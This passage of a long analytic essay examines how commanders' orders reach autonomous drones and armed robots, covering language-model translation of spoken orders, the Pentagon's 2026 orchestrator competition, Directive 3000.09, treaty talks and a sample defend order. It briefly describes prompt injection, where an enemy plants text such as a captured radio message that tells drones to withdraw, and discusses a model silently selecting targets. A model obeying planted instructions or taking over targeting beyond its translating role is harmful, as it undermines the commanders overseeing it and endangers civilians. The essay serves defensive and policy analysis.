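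Both designs face the same objection, that a constraint works only if the machine recognises the situation it covers. A rule against attacking hospital ships does nothing if the robot has classified the hospital ship as a warship. The governor would have blocked the attack on the funeral only if its input included the fact that the fighters were in a cemetery. The simulation supplied that fact, so it tested the governor's reasoning but not its ability to detect where the fighters were.

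The NPS group's first answer is a rule in its ontology that a vehicle must be able to identify every constraint in its mission. This would exclude a vehicle that lacks the right sensor. But the ontology records only whether a vehicle has this ability, not how often it makes mistakes. A robot that correctly recognises a friendly boat 95 per cent of the time could still be recorded as able to identify friendly boats. If it meets 20 of them and its errors are independent, the chance that it misidentifies at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

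The exception branch provides another answer when a robot cannot decide what it is looking at, since the robot can stop and do something safer. The decoy on the hospital ship is dangerous because it could make a robot confident in a wrong identification, in which case the robot would not take that branch.

That leaves human confirmation, the group's best answer. A person might know that a hospital ship is moored in the harbour and doubt even convincing signals. But that person needs a source of information other than the robot, and a working connection to the robot. The programme began with robots that are out of contact. If confirmation is required, such a robot must hold its fire when it cannot reach anyone, and a commander has to accept that some missions will fail as a result.

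Part of Arkin's reply is that a machine would only need to do better than people, not be perfect, because soldiers also misidentify targets and act out of fear and anger. He also has in mind narrow military situations, where a machine would have fewer things to recognise. The comparison with soldiers is fair, but it needs evidence from real sensors in real conditions, which a simulation that supplies the facts cannot provide. The governor does block an attack if it has no positive reason to fire. But if it recognises the fighters and fails to recognise the cemetery, it has a reason to fire and no prohibition against it.

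The objection is much weaker against limits that a machine can check with a clock, a map and a reliable measurement of its own position. The order to B Company bans artillery within 500 metres of Alder village. A robot could obey that without telling a villager from a soldier, provided its map and measured position were correct. But the rule covers the village rather than its people, so it would not protect a family that had fled to woods beyond the 500-metre limit.

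## Plain-language orders translated by language models

An officer who wanted to use the sailor-overboard order needed someone who knew AVCL to turn the rescue into goals and branches. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to respond to the text it receives, can now do much of that work. Its response can be a formal order as easily as an English paragraph, so a commander can speak or type an order in plain language and leave the formal version to the model.

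Language models can translate plain-language orders, which removes the obstacle that Kleiner and colleagues faced in the 1990s, when no software could interpret the third paragraph of an operations order. But unlike a parser, which rejects a sentence that doesn't fit its rules, a language model nearly always produces something, and a plausible mistake can look just like a correct plan.

### From a sentence to a moving vehicle

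Suppose B Company's commander has two small drones and says, "Watch the woods north of the bridge, don't let the villagers see you, and tell me if anyone heads south." A typical system would handle this order in five steps.

1. *Speech.* Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The commander can read the transcript, which would show an error such as "roads" for "woods".
2. *Model.* The language model combines the text with other information, such as a map, a list of drones and the company's standing orders.
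3. *Structured plan.* The model writes out tasks, places, times and limits in fixed fields. Here, each drone might watch half of the woods, stay at least 500 metres from Alder village and report anyone moving south.
4. *Validation.* An ordinary program checks that the drones exist, have enough power and will stay out of forbidden areas. An officer can read the plan or look at it on a map, and then approve or correct it.
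5. *Vehicle commands.* Another program turns the tasks into waypoints, heights and camera settings. From then on, a person can only watch, send a new order or take over the controls.

The 500 metres in the third step is a mistake. The commander never gave a distance, and the model may have taken the figure from the company's limit on artillery, which has nothing to do with being seen. Villagers might easily spot a drone 500 metres away. The transcript would contain no errors, and the validation program would confirm that the drones kept that distance. Only a person who compared the plan with what the commander wanted would notice the mistake, so the officer's check in the fourth step is the most important.

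Parts of this chain already exist, and *Team Players*, a 2026 article by Strachan in a maritime trade magazine, describes several. The US Army's Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface used statistical classifiers to infer a soldier's intent from speech. Two university projects, Word2Wave and OceanChat, use language models to turn instructions into structured mission plans for robot submarines. The company Primordial Labs sells Anura, which lets soldiers assign tasks to unmanned vehicles by voice. The article gives no error rates for these systems.

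### The Pentagon's competition for an "orchestrator"

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software that lets one person direct a group of drones. Its sponsors were the Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology) and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), calls for an "orchestrator" that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by machines and works with vehicles from different makers.

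The Pentagon wanted to give drones plain-language orders because commanders cannot spare a soldier to fly each one, as Ukrainian units do. This was a bigger problem than buying the drones, though the earlier Replicator programme, which set out to buy thousands quickly, had missed its delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). The Navy had run trials with several robots for more than a decade, but they involved simple or choreographed manoeuvres.

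Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. Constraints and priorities had no place in the five Ws. Donovan also wanted the human to always understand what the system was doing and why.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample commands from the guidance to companies, including "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which puts each craft behind and to the left of the one in front. A writer could easily put this command into BML once someone had specified the spacing.

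Another sample tells the craft to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". It omits what they should do if one does. They could report it, follow it, retreat or attack. The model also has to determine what counts as a threat. A human crew would probably know from the rest of the briefing, or would ask. The NPS format would have required the writer to name the next goal.

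Strachan quotes a third example, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". Its two limits may be incompatible. By the usual formula, a radar mounted 25 metres above the sea has a line of sight of about 4.12 × (√25 + √4), or 29 kilometres, to the top of a boat 4 metres high. A robot boat of that height would be within this range at 20 kilometres, though the radar might not detect something so small. The model has to drop one limit, find a compromise or ask the commander. If it doesn't ask, the commander may not realise there was a choice.

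The orchestrator cannot always ask the operator, because the guidance requires it to work with an unreliable connection, and it may eventually have to run on its own, without access to remote computers. It must also show operators realistically which machines they can still reach and what the machines are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is one of the best requirements in the competition, because an operator who sees a drone's last reported position on the screen could easily believe that the drone would still respond to an order to stop.

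Breaking Defense adds that the software should adapt its plan to new information without asking for instructions. This is hard to reconcile with Donovan's wish that the human always understand the system. For example, if the model rewrites the plan while the connection is down for 20 minutes, the commander understands only the old plan.

### Stages and results so far

The organisers planned about six months of "sprints", each harder than the last. Companies could enter only before the first sprint, and any that failed one would be eliminated. Those that performed well were to move directly to further contracts. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases, starting with software and ending with real-world testing. The later phases include finding targets and eventually attacking them, so a misread order could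 have much worse consequences than in the first phase.

The announcement does not specify how many orders the software may misread in a sprint. A company can complete a demonstration with software that misreads one order in fifty, particularly if its staff have practised the scenario, but that error rate would be far too high for attacks.

It can be hard to tell from a demonstration what the human decided. In Swarm Forge, an experiment the Pentagon held five days before the launch, a leading drone directed three others against three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both accounts may be true if the human chose the targets and the drone located them, but an outsider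 would need to see the order and the log to be sure.

No winner of the competition has been publicly announced yet. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the department's 19 November announcement that it will publish the results when the competition is complete. The competition was originally scheduled to end in the summer. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, who manages the Pentagon's unmanned systems, said that the orchestrator "places the operator at the center" and that the work with companies would reduce operators' workload. The announcement gives no measurements to support this.

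Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been setting up organisations that could use the software. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems. Strasiser now also helps to run Project Agincourt, which is preparing a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability. The earlier milestones that Vincent lists concern careers in robotics, the command's legal powers and the choice of its commander, and none covers how accurately software must translate orders.

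### The conditions that AI companies set

OpenAI joined the competition as a supplier to two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI also entered, and The Decoder reports that they were working together on the entire project.

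Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm* describes a separate agreement, made public in the same week as the withdrawal, that lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Although Google declined to build this product, that wording could still cover a similar use of its models by someone else.

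Anthropic submitted a proposal too, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). At the time, the company was demanding guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its AI for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight. The Pentagon refused, saying it could use commercial AI in any way US law allowed, whatever the manufacturer's guidelines. At the end of February, Hegseth ordered the department to bar its contractors and their partners from doing business with Anthropic. Entering the competition was compatible with Anthropic's condition on weapons if a person would approve each attack, but the launch announcement did not require such approval.

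Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control how the drones behave, which is close to OpenAI's condition.

How much this condition achieves depends on the order the model has to translate. "Attack the truck at grid 4417" specifies the target. But if the order is "Deal with the trucks near the pier" and the model turns it into a list of three vehicles to attack, the model has in effect selected the targets, even though its only job was translation. A supplier that wants to rule this out needs a technical limit as well as a contract. The formal language between the model and the drones could provide one. If the model's part of the language has no verb for "attack", or if only a person can fill in the target field, the model cannot write an attack order by itself.

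### Reading intent and playing it back

In the Dutch study *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could extract a commander's intent from free text and show the commander its interpretation. They note that software can generate many courses of action and simulate each one, but it needs the commander's intent to determine which result is best. Someone normally has to program that intent by hand, which takes valuable time.

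The tool analysed the commander's language and grammar to find the relevant information in the text. It then presented its interpretation to the commander, partly as a picture, much as subordinates "brief back" an order to show that they have understood it. Finally, it derived a measure of effectiveness from the commander's intent, so that a computer could score the result of each simulated plan.

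Schadd and colleagues proposed a metric for how well a tool understands intent and showed the results to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool understood and liked being able to check its interpretation. This is encouraging, but their surprise depends on what they expected, and liking the chance to check an interpretation doesn't show that they would catch errors in it. A stronger test would put known mistakes into some of the interpretations and count how many the officers found. The article appeared in a 2025 issue, but its identifier dates from 2022, so the method is probably older than the language models that companies use now.

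A playback is useful only if software produces it from the plan that the machines will carry out. If a language model rephrases the commander's sentence instead, the paraphrase may be right while the plan is wrong. In the example of the woods, the commander would approve the paraphrase "the drones will avoid being seen by the villagers". A playback of the plan, "the drones will stay 500 metres from the village", would give the commander a chance to object.

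People find it harder to notice something missing from a playback than something wrong in it. One remedy is to show each part of the commander's original order beside the line of the plan that deals with it. If the plan had no line for "don't let the villagers see you", the commander would see a blank space. The display could also mark every detail the model added, such as the 500 metres.

The *measure of effectiveness* needs the same scrutiny. B Company's commander wants the battalion across the river by noon "with no enemy left who can fire on the crossing". Suppose the software awards one point for each per cent of the vehicles across by noon and subtracts five for each enemy mortar within range. A plan that gets every vehicle across but leaves one mortar scores 95, while one that gets 90 per cent across and leaves no mortars scores 90. The software ranks the first plan higher, although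 neither meets the commander's intent and he or she might well choose the second.

A flaw in the measure is more serious when the software searches through many plans. If it tests 1,000 plans and the measure greatly overrates ten of them, those ten will probably be at the top of the list, and the officer will see mostly overrated plans. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research institute, warns of a related effect when AI ranks options for a commander. It says the ranking begins to shape how the commander sees the situation before any deliberation, so the commander considers fewer possibilities. The institute wants commanders to question the software's assumptions. To do that here, they would need to see the points for vehicles and mortars as well as the final ranking.

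### A formal order in between, or direct control

Developers can use a language model in two main ways. The model can write an order in a formal language such as BML, C2SIM or AVCL, and people and conventional software then check the order before other programs carry it out. Or the model can command the vehicles directly, reading their reports and adjusting their movements. Word2Wave and OceanChat are closer to the first design because they produce structured mission plans. The Pentagon's competition announcement does not prescribe either design, though the officials who want AI only to translate are in effect asking for the first.

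Strachan lists several weaknesses of language models. They fill gaps with assumptions, and small changes in phrasing can alter the result. They can also invent facts, reason badly about time or misjudge physical conditions. An enemy can plant text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). With a formal order between the plain-language order and the machine, different checks would catch different errors.

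| Error | Example at Alder | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The plan uses a third drone that doesn't exist | A comparison with the list of vehicles |
| Wrong sequence | 1st Platoon goes to the bridge before 2nd Platoon clears the woods | An officer looking at a timeline |
| Dropped limit | The plan omits the ban on going north of the railway line | A comparison with the commander's original order |
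| Added assumption | "Out of sight" becomes 500 metres | An officer, if the display marks additions |
| Physical mismatch | The drones lack the battery power for the journey | A calculation or simulation |
| Planted instruction | A captured radio message tells the drones to withdraw | A rule that only verified senders can change tasks |

Software alone can deal with the errors involving the invented drone and the battery. The other errors can all produce a well-formed order, so the formal language helps mainly by letting people see them. If the model commands the drones directly, people may discover the same errors only from what the drones do. A designer can still add some protection, such as a separate program that stops any drone at the railway line. That program must be able to read the limit, so even direct control needs a small formal language for its limits.

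The formal language must also be able to express what the commander wants. Even a good model writing in C2LG would have to leave out the ban on crossing the railway line or put it in a comment that the drones ignore, so AVCL would be a better choice for this order.

Direct control has an advantage when something happens that the order language cannot describe. Unlike the Canadian drone agent of 2009, a language model could read a chat message about a family in the target building and stop the attack within seconds. If it had to write a new order and wait for an officer to approve it, the missile might hit first.

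A system can combine the two designs by treating stopping differently from attacking. The model could hold fire, turn back or ask for help without approval, but would need an approved formal order to attack, enter a new area or lift a limit. A false alarm would then waste time and perhaps make the mission fail, and an enemy could cause one by planting fake warnings. This is still better than letting planted text start an attack.

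Approval works only if the machine carries out the order that the officer approved, which is also the NPS group's second condition. A language model can turn the same sentence into different plans on different occasions, so the system should store the approved plan rather than translate the sentence again on board each drone. A disconnected drone that has to change its plan could choose among branches the officer has already seen, but this would make it less adaptable than the competition's organisers seem to want.

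People's attention is another limit. Suppose a headquarters sends 200 orders a day and the model translates 99 per cent of them correctly, leaving an average of two wrong orders a day. If officers catch nine errors out of ten, one wrong order gets through about every five days. If they get used to seeing correct plans and catch only half, one gets through about every day. A headquarters could reduce the demand on officers' attention by approving routine movements automatically and saving their time for orders that involve weapons or new areas, provided that conventional software, rather than the model that translated the orders, sorts them.

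### Whether free language carries intent better

The argument for plain language is strongest for purposes and priorities. When Kleiner and colleagues reduced a corps commander's intent to a table, they lost the reason for the whole operation. A model that receives the full paragraph can take that reason into account, so if a bridge is destroyed, it may propose looking for a ford even though nobody wrote a contingency plan for that. Commanders also don't have to learn a notation, and a soldier under fire can talk while keeping both hands on a weapon. However, Breaking Defense points out that AI still handles speech less well than text, and battlefields are noisy.

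Language models may also supply some of what Pigeau and McCann call implicit intent. Nobody in B Company wrote that soldiers should not use villagers as cover, but a model has learned from a great deal of writing in which people condemn such things, and it could apply that knowledge without a specific rule. This weakens the claim that a machine always "works to rule", although a model may still fail to use what it knows in a particular plan.

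Strachan argues the opposite, because robots need precise tasks and commanders' sentences are often imprecise, so the model has to guess. Many military words also have special meanings that a model might miss. It might take "delay", for example, in its everyday sense of making someone late. A formal language with fixed definitions prevents this only if the model chooses the right term. Strachan wants commanders to state any delegation of authority clearly, with limits and a way to reverse it, so that the model does not have to infer it.

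Both sides are describing a model's ability to add something the commander did not say. The model uses this ability to work out the unstated purpose behind "seize the bridge", and also to turn "out of sight" into 500 metres. Developers cannot remove the bad guesses without also losing good ones, but they can make the guesses visible by having the model write a formal order and playing it back. Combining free language for the commander with a formal language for the machines is therefore better than using either alone.

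Human subordinates also guess, so a language model should be compared with them. Researchers could give a model the battalion orders and situation reports from Shattuck's experiment, then have the battalion commanders judge its answers and the company commanders' without knowing which came from a machine. To meet Stewart's objection, the commanders should judge whether each answer falls within their intent. Researchers should also repeat the test with slightly different wording to see whether the model's answers change. A model could do better than the company commanders on average and still be riskier in one respect, because sixteen drones running the same model may all misread an order in the same way at the same time, whereas sixteen officers misread it in different ways.

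## What the rules on autonomous weapons require of an order

The law of armed conflict limits an attack the same way whether an officer wrote the order or a language model translated it, and whether soldiers or robots carry it out. It puts duties on people, who meet them partly by what they write in an order and partly by what they check before and after sending it. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the main rules on attacks most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of those rules as customary law, which binds every state.

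### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

*Distinction* means attacking only enemy fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

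Those circumstances can change within hours. In the invented order, B Company's wounded go to the farm at the crossroads. In the morning the building is just a farm, but once the wounded arrive it is a medical post, which the enemy must not attack. If the company then put a mortar in the barn, the enemy might lawfully fire at the building after giving a warning. A map database that lists the building as "farm" would miss both changes. People's status can change too. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target, although he still wears the same uniform.

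*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The two have no common unit, and the advantage depends on what else is happening. Suppose a shot at an enemy truck on the river road would probably kill one bystander. A commander might lawfully accept that if the truck carried a mortar crew about to shell 200 soldiers on the bridge, but probably not if it was empty and driving away. An order with a fixed limit of one civilian death would permit both shots, and a limit of zero would forbid both. Arkin's ethical governor had the same difficulty, because someone had to set the acceptable level of civilian harm before the software could apply it.

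*Precautions* are the practical steps that protect civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm to civilians, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. What is feasible varies, so a commander who has a drone overhead must check more than a commander who doesn't. The duty continues after the order is sent. Commanders and planners must cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm would be excessive. George Mason University's C2SIM server has no command for withdrawing a single order, which would be a serious defect if the order went to an armed robot.

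These rules do not expressly require a person to make every judgement at the moment of firing. Commanders already make some in advance, for example when they order artillery to hit a road junction in an hour's time. The dispute is over how long, and across how large an area, one human judgement remains a sound basis for an attack. If B Company's commander confirms at 1130 that the fields by the river are empty, that is a good basis for an attack at 1135 but a poor one for an attack at 1600, when families may have come back to feed their animals. Gunners also know roughly where a shell will land, whereas an autonomous weapon can strike anywhere in a large area, long after the human judgement it depends on.

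### Directive 3000.09 and human judgement

The best-known national policy on such weapons is the Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023 (Department of Defense, 2023). An official quoted by the department called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the department had not radically changed its policy, and considered it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The definition of an autonomous weapon system barely changed. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person.

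The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define the phrase. The directive provides for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so the phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every shot. A person may exercise the judgement earlier, when choosing the weapon, the place and the time. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. An officer writing an order must meet this requirement even if the designers have met theirs.

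Neither use of "appropriate" in the directive can be turned into a field in an order. Software can record that Captain Smith approved an attack at 1412, but not whether he understood what he was approving. Several of the directive's other requirements are much easier to express as data.

### Time, area and stopping

Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other conditions, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The Naval Postgraduate School built a similar rule into its missions, where a robot that is about to break a limit takes the exception branch.

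Order languages can express all of this, but C2LG's general rule makes the end time optional. A human platoon can manage without one because it will ask when it can leave, but an armed machine with no end time has no way to determine when it has gone beyond what its commander intended. C2LG does require an end time for "rest", and a version for armed robots could sensibly require one for fighting too.

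The order must also specify the place more carefully than an ordinary order does. "At NORTH-BANK" specifies where a unit should be, but the directive limits where engagements happen. A robot that stays on the river bank may have a missile with a range of four kilometres, so its order needs one area for the robot and another for its fire.

The directive refers to intentions rather than to the text of an order. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the *commander's intent* allow. The commander's intent is therefore one of the standards for deciding whether a weapon has failed. Most order languages so far would give the machine the intent as free text or not at all, so the machine could not check its actions against the intent.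 A person would have to do that, probably afterwards.

### Who selects the target

The directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank.

In C2LG, the phrase for the affected party determines whether the officer or the machine selects the target. The officer selects it by ordering the destruction of a named enemy tank platoon, provided the robot can tell that platoon from others. If the order is to destroy any tank of a certain model in area Alpha, the machine selects the target. The machine also does so when an order to block a road doesn't name an enemy, an omission that C2LG's 2009 rule allows.

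This distinction is useful, but it does not show whether anyone checks for bystanders. The simulated Canadian drone at Manassas would probably count as semi-autonomous under the directive because an officer had picked its target, even though it had no operator to watch for bystanders.

The classification affects how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. So are some defensive weapons that operators supervise, such as those that protect crewed ships and staffed bases from sudden or massed attacks, and those that protect deployed robotic vehicles. These defensive exemptions apply only when the targets are equipment,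 not people. The simulated ground vehicles in NATO's Autonomous Systems Extension, which shot at approaching drones without confirmation, might qualify if an operator could stop them, but not if the same order let them shoot at soldiers.

Commanders must not use a weapon outside these exemptions without specific approval, so a badly written order could break the policy even if the weapon had passed every review. Software could catch some of these errors. If a weapon is approved only for targets that a person selects, the software could reject an order that gives a type of target but no specific one. This check would matter most for the weapons that Tan (2026) describes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which can act autonomously but are in service as semi-autonomous weapons only as a matter of policy, because the order may be one of the few places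 where the policy limits what they do.

### New orders and old tests

The directive requires a new senior review if changes to an approved autonomous weapon make its missions, targets or surroundings substantially different from those originally approved. It also requires more testing for new "operating states" and may require a full operational test after changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the weapon can move between states.

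These rules cover changes to the weapon. An order language makes it harder to tell changing a weapon from using it, because an officer who writes a mission with 49 goals has in effect written a small program. If each goal uses a behaviour that testers have already approved, the mission is probably ordinary use. But the testers may never have seen those behaviours in that sequence, and the copying errors in the Naval Postgraduate School's files arose in the sequence. Adding a verb to a robot's vocabulary is more clearly a change to the weapon. A robot approved to escort convoys would probably need a new review before anyone could order it to ambush one.

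Operators also need an interface that clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. A plain BML order does not show this, as the Canadian drone experiment demonstrated. A field for the level of approval would fix this if the receiving system followed it.

### What the directive leaves out, and its pending revision

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so Fraunhofer's camera robots would be outside it even if they belonged to the US Army. It is less clear whether the directive covers software that turns a commander's sentence into an order for an armed drone. Such software might count as part of the weapon system, or as a planning tool that sends messages to it. If it counts as a planning tool, it could select the targets, as in the earlier example of "the trucks near the pier", and the weapon that received its list could still look semi-autonomous.

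The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would address this gap by making the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee approved its own version on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, says it emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill's text does not specify what that judgement would involve, so the bill would put the directive's vaguest phrase into law without making it clearer.

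President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego warned against shortening tests or reducing commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was due by early September 2026, and Tan described it as still pending in late July. Of the requirements in the 2023 text, the limits on time and area would be the worst to lose, because an order can meet them most directly.

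According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners have three different policy formulations between them on human judgement and control. Two countries' robots could therefore receive the same C2SIM order, but one country's policy could require a person to do more than the other's.

### The treaty talks in 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though states have discussed one for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of targets a system can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits would fit easily into a machine-readable order. Later drafts of a possible agreement added language on human judgement and control suited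 to the context, which would be hard to turn into data.

The group then had to report to the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article that favours a treaty, describes the report the group adopted in September as heavily watered down. Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day. Early in the week, a clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

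Løvold describes how the text shrank during the last night. By about two in the morning, "a protocol" had been changed to "an instrument", which might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

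Under this mandate, the expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and most participating governments thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward".

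Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the count midway through the conference, but Jurist explains that it includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. The 98 are still a large majority of the convention's members. The convention decides by consensus, however, so the majority made little difference, and Russia and the US can block a binding text again in 2028.

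The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Another, passed in December 2024 by 166 to 3, led to consultations in New York in 2025. Assembly resolutions don't bind states, but the Assembly can start negotiations on a treaty, and Løvold thinks states that are serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the ones with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

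### The Red Cross proposal

The proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would be the easiest to translate into orders. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It recommends restricting all other autonomous weapons to certain types of targets and to situations where no civilians are present, and limiting the duration, area and scale of their use. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

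In August, the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General renewed their call for a treaty by the end of 2026 (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, 2026). The ICRC published a working paper the same month on the elements of a binding agreement (ICRC, 2026). After the Geneva conference, it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

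Most of these limits could be fields in an order, but people have to apply the ban on unpredictable weapons when they design and approve a weapon, because an order cannot make an unpredictable machine predictable. An order can express only part of the limit on situations. An officer can write "no civilians present" as a condition, but then the machine must be able to detect civilians, or someone must keep watching for them.

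None of Directive 3000.09, the 1977 protocol and the ICRC's 2021 recommendations mentions BML, C2SIM or any other data standard for orders. The content of the Geneva mandate is not yet settled. An army could therefore follow the directive with a handwritten order, or violate the directive while using the current C2SIM standard. The people who write these rules and the people who write the message standards have worked largely separately on the same limits. The expert group's next two years would be a good time to bring them together, since a coalition can check a limit on duration more easily if everyone records it in the same field.

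### An order to defend the north bank

By noon B Company has taken the bridge at Alder, and 2nd Battalion is still crossing. The company commander expects a counterattack from the north and has a section of four armed ground robots. In the reduced form of C2LG that Fraunhofer used for its robots, the order to them might be:

```
defend  B-COY  ROBOT-SECTION  at NORTH-BANK  start at 1200  label-9
```

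The commander has decided that the robots will defend, where they will do it and when they will start. Sending armed robots implies that they may have to fire, but the order has no word for this. The order leaves the robots to determine what counts as an attacker, whether to shoot at people as well as vehicles, how far away to shoot, how much danger to civilians is acceptable and when to stop. In practice, programmers will have settled some of these questions months earlier, without knowing about Alder.

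If a tractor came down the road from the woods at 1400, a platoon leader would see a farmer going home, or at least stop the tractor and look. The robots' response would depend entirely on their software, so nobody could predict it from the order. Under Directive 3000.09, the order is also an order to an autonomous weapon system, because the machine selects the targets. The defensive exemptions would not apply if the machine might fire at people.

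A fuller version could look like this:

```
Task         defend NORTH-BANK, label-9
Tasker       B Company commander
Taskee       ROBOT-SECTION
Why          so that 2nd Battalion can keep crossing
Time         1200 to 1600
Fire area    from the river north to the railway line
Targets      armoured vehicles
Never        people on foot, other vehicles, buildings
Scale        at most 6 engagements
Permission   commander approves each target; no reply means hold fire
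Abort if     civilians within 200 m of the target, position uncertain,
             or commander cancels
On abort     hold fire, stay in place, report
```

Alder village is south of the river, so the fire area excludes it. The added fields help with the rules as follows.

| Added field | What it helps to meet | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Target types and exclusions | Distinction, and the ICRC's limits on targets | Whether the robot has identified a vehicle correctly, or its crew has surrendered |
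| End time and fire area | The directive's limits on engagements | Whether civilians enter the area before 1600 |
| Number of engagements | Limits on scale | Whether a particular shot is excessive |
| Permission | Human judgement, including on proportionality | Whether the commander has enough time and information |
| Abort conditions | The duty to cancel or suspend, and the directive's rule on stopping or asking | Events that nobody listed or the sensors miss |

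The effects of the limits on time and area multiply. If groups of civilians turn up at random across the fields throughout the afternoon, halving the area and cutting the task from four hours to one reduces the expected number of encounters by a factor of eight. The commander can also check half the fields more thoroughly than all of them, and look again before renewing the order at 1300.

The order has no field for proportionality and can only refer the question to a person, through the permission field. Besides the target's type and distance, the request has to give the commander a picture, the robot's estimate of who is nearby, and an idea of what will happen if the robot holds fire. Even then, proportionality depends on facts about the wider battle that the robot may not have, such as whether half the battalion is still on the bridge.

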